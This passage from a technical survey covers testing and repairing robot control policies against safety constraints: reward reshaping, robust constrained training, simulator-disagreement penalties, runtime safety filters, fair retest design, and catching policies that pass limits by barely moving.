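Developers can change rewards to target the rules that a policy breaks most. In *ROVER* (2025), Sakano, An and colleagues wrote rules in signal temporal logic for a simulated racing game and a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. They collected 100 rollouts of each policy and computed a robustness value for every rule. They strengthened the relevant penalties, such as those for speeding or staying close to an obstacle, retrained the policy and tested it again.

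| Rule | Compliant rollouts | Worst robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below the speed limit | 30% → 83% | −12 → −10 |
| Game: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −19 → −19 |
| Game: do not accelerate in a sharp turn | 87% → 95% | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% → 36% | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −1.66 → −0.88 |
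| Robot: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | −0.23 → −0.22 |

Compliance rose for every rule, but the worst violation hardly changed for four of them. Leaving the track became rare without becoming any less severe. (The published average gain of 43.8 percentage points counts the rule on sharp turns as a gain of 53 points. Its own table shows 27, which makes the average 39.5.)

The robot's improvement may not come entirely from the new penalties. The first policy had trained for only 500 episodes, and the second trained for a few hundred more. Neither penalty directly rewarded reaching the goal sooner, yet compliance with the time limit tripled, which suggests that the extra training helped. Training another policy for the same extra episodes with the old rewards would have separated the two effects.

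Goel and colleagues improved a plug-insertion policy by retraining it on individual failures that their search had found. They retrained a separate copy of the policy on each of two shapes, together with the original plug. Success in simulation rose from 25% to 88% on the first shape and from 45% to 94% on the second. On the physical arm, it rose from 22.5% to 90% on the first and from 55% to 82.5% on the second.

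After retraining, one copy of the controller stayed at 96% on the original plug in simulation, but the other fell from 96% to 87.5%. Goel and colleagues write that retraining preserved performance on this plug, which is true only of the first copy. They also tested each copy on the shape used to retrain it, so that result doesn't show whether the copy can handle new shapes.

In *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness*, Goel (2026) trained a generative model on shapes from the earlier search. The model proposes new failure-inducing shapes in seconds instead of hours, and it found one for over 80% of objects outside its training set. Retraining a grasping network on such shapes raised its success on unfamiliar objects by up to 21% in simulation and 30% on a physical robot, compared with retraining only on the original shapes. Extra training alone therefore does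 not explain the gain. Both studies measured task success, and neither shows whether the retrained policies use less force.

### Optimising against a set of possible dynamics

Domain randomisation, the usual way to prepare a policy for uncertain physics, trains the policy in many simulations with different friction, mass and other parameters. If the cost limit applies to the average over these simulations, a policy can meet the limit and still be dangerous in one of them. For example, a policy with a cost of zero in nine simulations and 40 in the tenth has an average cost of 4, which is within a limit of 5. If the real robot resembles the tenth simulation, the policy's cost will be eight times the limit.

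Robust constrained training applies the limit to the worst member of a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_r^P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_c^P(\pi) \le \kappa.$$

The set has to include physics close to the real robot's. If the set is too large, the policy has to guard against physics that will never occur.

The usual training method, which adjusts a weight on the cost until the policy complies, may fail on such problems. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give a two-state example in which uncertainty about the dynamics removes the convexity that the method's guarantee relies on. (Their numerical example demands a level of safety that no policy in it can reach, but the problem also appears at levels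 that some policies can.)

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give a simple example of the same failure for a limit on expected peak cost. At every step, a policy can continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, or stop, for a final reward of 4 and no cost. The discount factor is 0.9 and the expected peak cost may be at most 0.4. The best permitted policy stops with a probability of 0.2 at each step and earns about 25.7. But if training subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, no weight makes this policy score highest. Below a weight of 152, the highest-scoring policy never stops, earning 80 and breaking the limit. Above 152, it stops at once and earns only 4.

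Both teams therefore switch between two goals instead of adding them together. Ma and colleagues' method improves safety when the policy breaks a limit under the worst dynamics, and improves reward otherwise. It keeps a record of the best permitted policy so far. Its guarantee leaves an error that grows with the size of the set of dynamics. In a small grid world, they trained a policy on firm ground while allowing for errors in the dynamics, and it learned a long, safe route. The same kind of training without this allowance produced a shorter route that becomes unsafe when the ground is slippery.

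Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested their method on a cart that balances a pole, adding random changes to gravity with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2.0 in the test. Their policy had a peak cost of zero, while a standard method trained without the changes exceeded the limit. In a second task, a simulated running robot had to limit its joint torques. Their policy again met the limit and earned the highest reward, but the changes to gravity were smaller in the test (1.5) than in training (2.0), so the second test provides little evidence about conditions beyond the training range. Neither task limits a contact force.

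### Penalising disagreement between simulators

In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) avoid searching for the worst dynamics. At every training step, they send the same state and action to $n$ simulators with different physical parameters and compare the predicted next states. Training then uses the cost

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\big),$$

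where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of the next state predicted by simulator $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the simulators differ only in fixture stiffness. They all predict the same motion while the tool moves through free space, so the penalty is zero. Once the tool is 0.3 mm into the fixture, stiffnesses of 15, 20 and 25 N/mm produce forces of 4.5, 6 and 7.5 N. The predictions then diverge and the penalty rises, so training discourages the policy from striking the fixture hard.

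The method comes with a proof that the policy meets its cost limit on the real robot, provided the penalty is at least as large as the harm simulator errors could do. Checking that condition requires data from the robot. If every simulator shares the same mistake, such as a missing hole in the socket's collision shape, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be zero.

For the hardware tests, the team trained policies with five seeds and ran each one five times on a remote-controlled race car or ten times on a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on both robots, while those trained with the penalty met it on both. On the car, the penalty-trained policies also earned more reward, because the faster policies trained without it often overshot the target. With the penalty, the four-legged robot completed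 every trial without falling. With another robust training method, used at its default settings, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

As and colleagues varied the number of simulators in three tasks. Eight were enough to meet the limit in all three, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32.

### Filtering actions while the robot runs

A runtime filter leaves the policy as it is. One common type, the control barrier function, replaces each action $u_\pi$ from the policy with the closest action $u$ that doesn't reduce the margin $m$ too quickly:

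$$\min_u \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot m \ge -\alpha m.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a clearance margin of 0.3 m, the robot may approach an obstacle at up to 0.6 m/s, and it must slow down as the margin shrinks. If the distance reading is 0.1 m too long, the filter lets the robot keep approaching until it is 0.1 m inside the required clearance. A filter for contact force also needs a model to predict the force, so it depends on the same stiffness estimates as the simulation.

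Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested several filters from SPARK, a benchmark for humanoid safety. A simulated humanoid had to use its arms to reach targets among static obstacles. The table shows how many simulation steps the robot spent in collision.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
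| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Four filters look equally good with five obstacles, and the best one differs between 15 and 30 obstacles. Three filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that the obstacles' exact arrangement mattered as well as their number. The ranking is uncertain because it comes from few runs of a single task.

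The team also perturbed the distances that the filters received, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10 and delays of up to ten steps. The potential-field filter's collisions rose sharply with low and medium noise, but it had the fewest under delay. A test with only one kind of sensor error could therefore lead to the wrong choice of filter.

In some runs, the filter repeatedly reported "No Solution", though Ghosh and colleagues did not count how often. This can happen when obstacles on both sides require the robot to move in opposite directions. A tester should therefore perturb the filter's inputs as well as the policy's, and record how often the filter finds no safe action and what the robot does then.

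### A fair retest

Suppose a tester finds violations when varying either friction or fixture stiffness, then retrains the insertion policy on varied values of both. The retest has to keep the original 7.5 N limit, force sampling rate and force filter, even if training used a stricter limit. The tester also has to decide before retraining which perturbations to withhold from it.

| Test | Example | What violations would suggest |
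|---|---|---|
| Original failures | The 40 saved runs that broke the limit | The repair did not fix the known problem |
| Fresh cases of the same kind | 1,000 new starts, with new friction and stiffness values from the same ranges | The policy learned the particular cases |
| Withheld perturbations | Delay and force-sensor offset, which retraining never varied | The repair is narrow or caused a new weakness |
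| New search | 10,000 simulations against the repaired policy, as many as in the first search | The weakness has moved |
| Nominal condition | 1,000 unperturbed runs | The repair damaged ordinary performance |

The tester should rerun the old policy alongside the new one. If the simulator is random, some of the 40 failures were partly bad luck, and the old policy may break the limit in only 25 of those cases the second time. If the repaired policy breaks it in 20, the improvement is then from 25 to 20, not from 40 to 20. Where possible, the tester should also run a third policy that had the same amount of extra training but without perturbations.

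A repaired controller needs a new search, not just a replay of the most harmful perturbation from the first one, because the first search found that perturbation by exploiting the old policy. For this reason, Fan and colleagues rebuilt their search models for each hardened policy. If the new search finds nothing, the tester can tighten the limit to check that the search can still find violations.

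Once a withheld perturbation influences a repair, it is no longer useful as a withheld test. If the policy fails under delay and the tester adds delay to training, the retest needs a different withheld perturbation.

### Why a robot that barely moves can pass

One of the repairs that Liu and colleagues tried on Ant-Circle produced policies with zero cost in normal tests and under all three types of error in their main comparison. They were the safest policies for that task, but they earned a reward of 0.65, compared with 187 for the basic policy, so they hardly moved around the circle.

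Liu and colleagues marked these policies as failures and excluded every policy with less than 30% of the basic policy's reward. This threshold excludes a robot that stands still, but a policy could lose two-thirds of its reward and remain in the comparison.

For a manipulation task, a tester can use the engagement rate and compliant success. Suppose each of three insertion policies runs 100 times:

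| Policy | Engaged | Violations | Violations per engaged run | Compliant successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 19 | 20% | 70 |
| Repair A | 90 | 9 | 10% | 76 |
| Repair B | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6 |

Repair B has the fewest violations, but only because the robot now rarely attempts the task. Each attempt is as dangerous as before. A tester could require, before seeing any results, that violations per engaged run fall by at least a third and that compliant success doesn't fall. Repair A meets both requirements and repair B meets neither.
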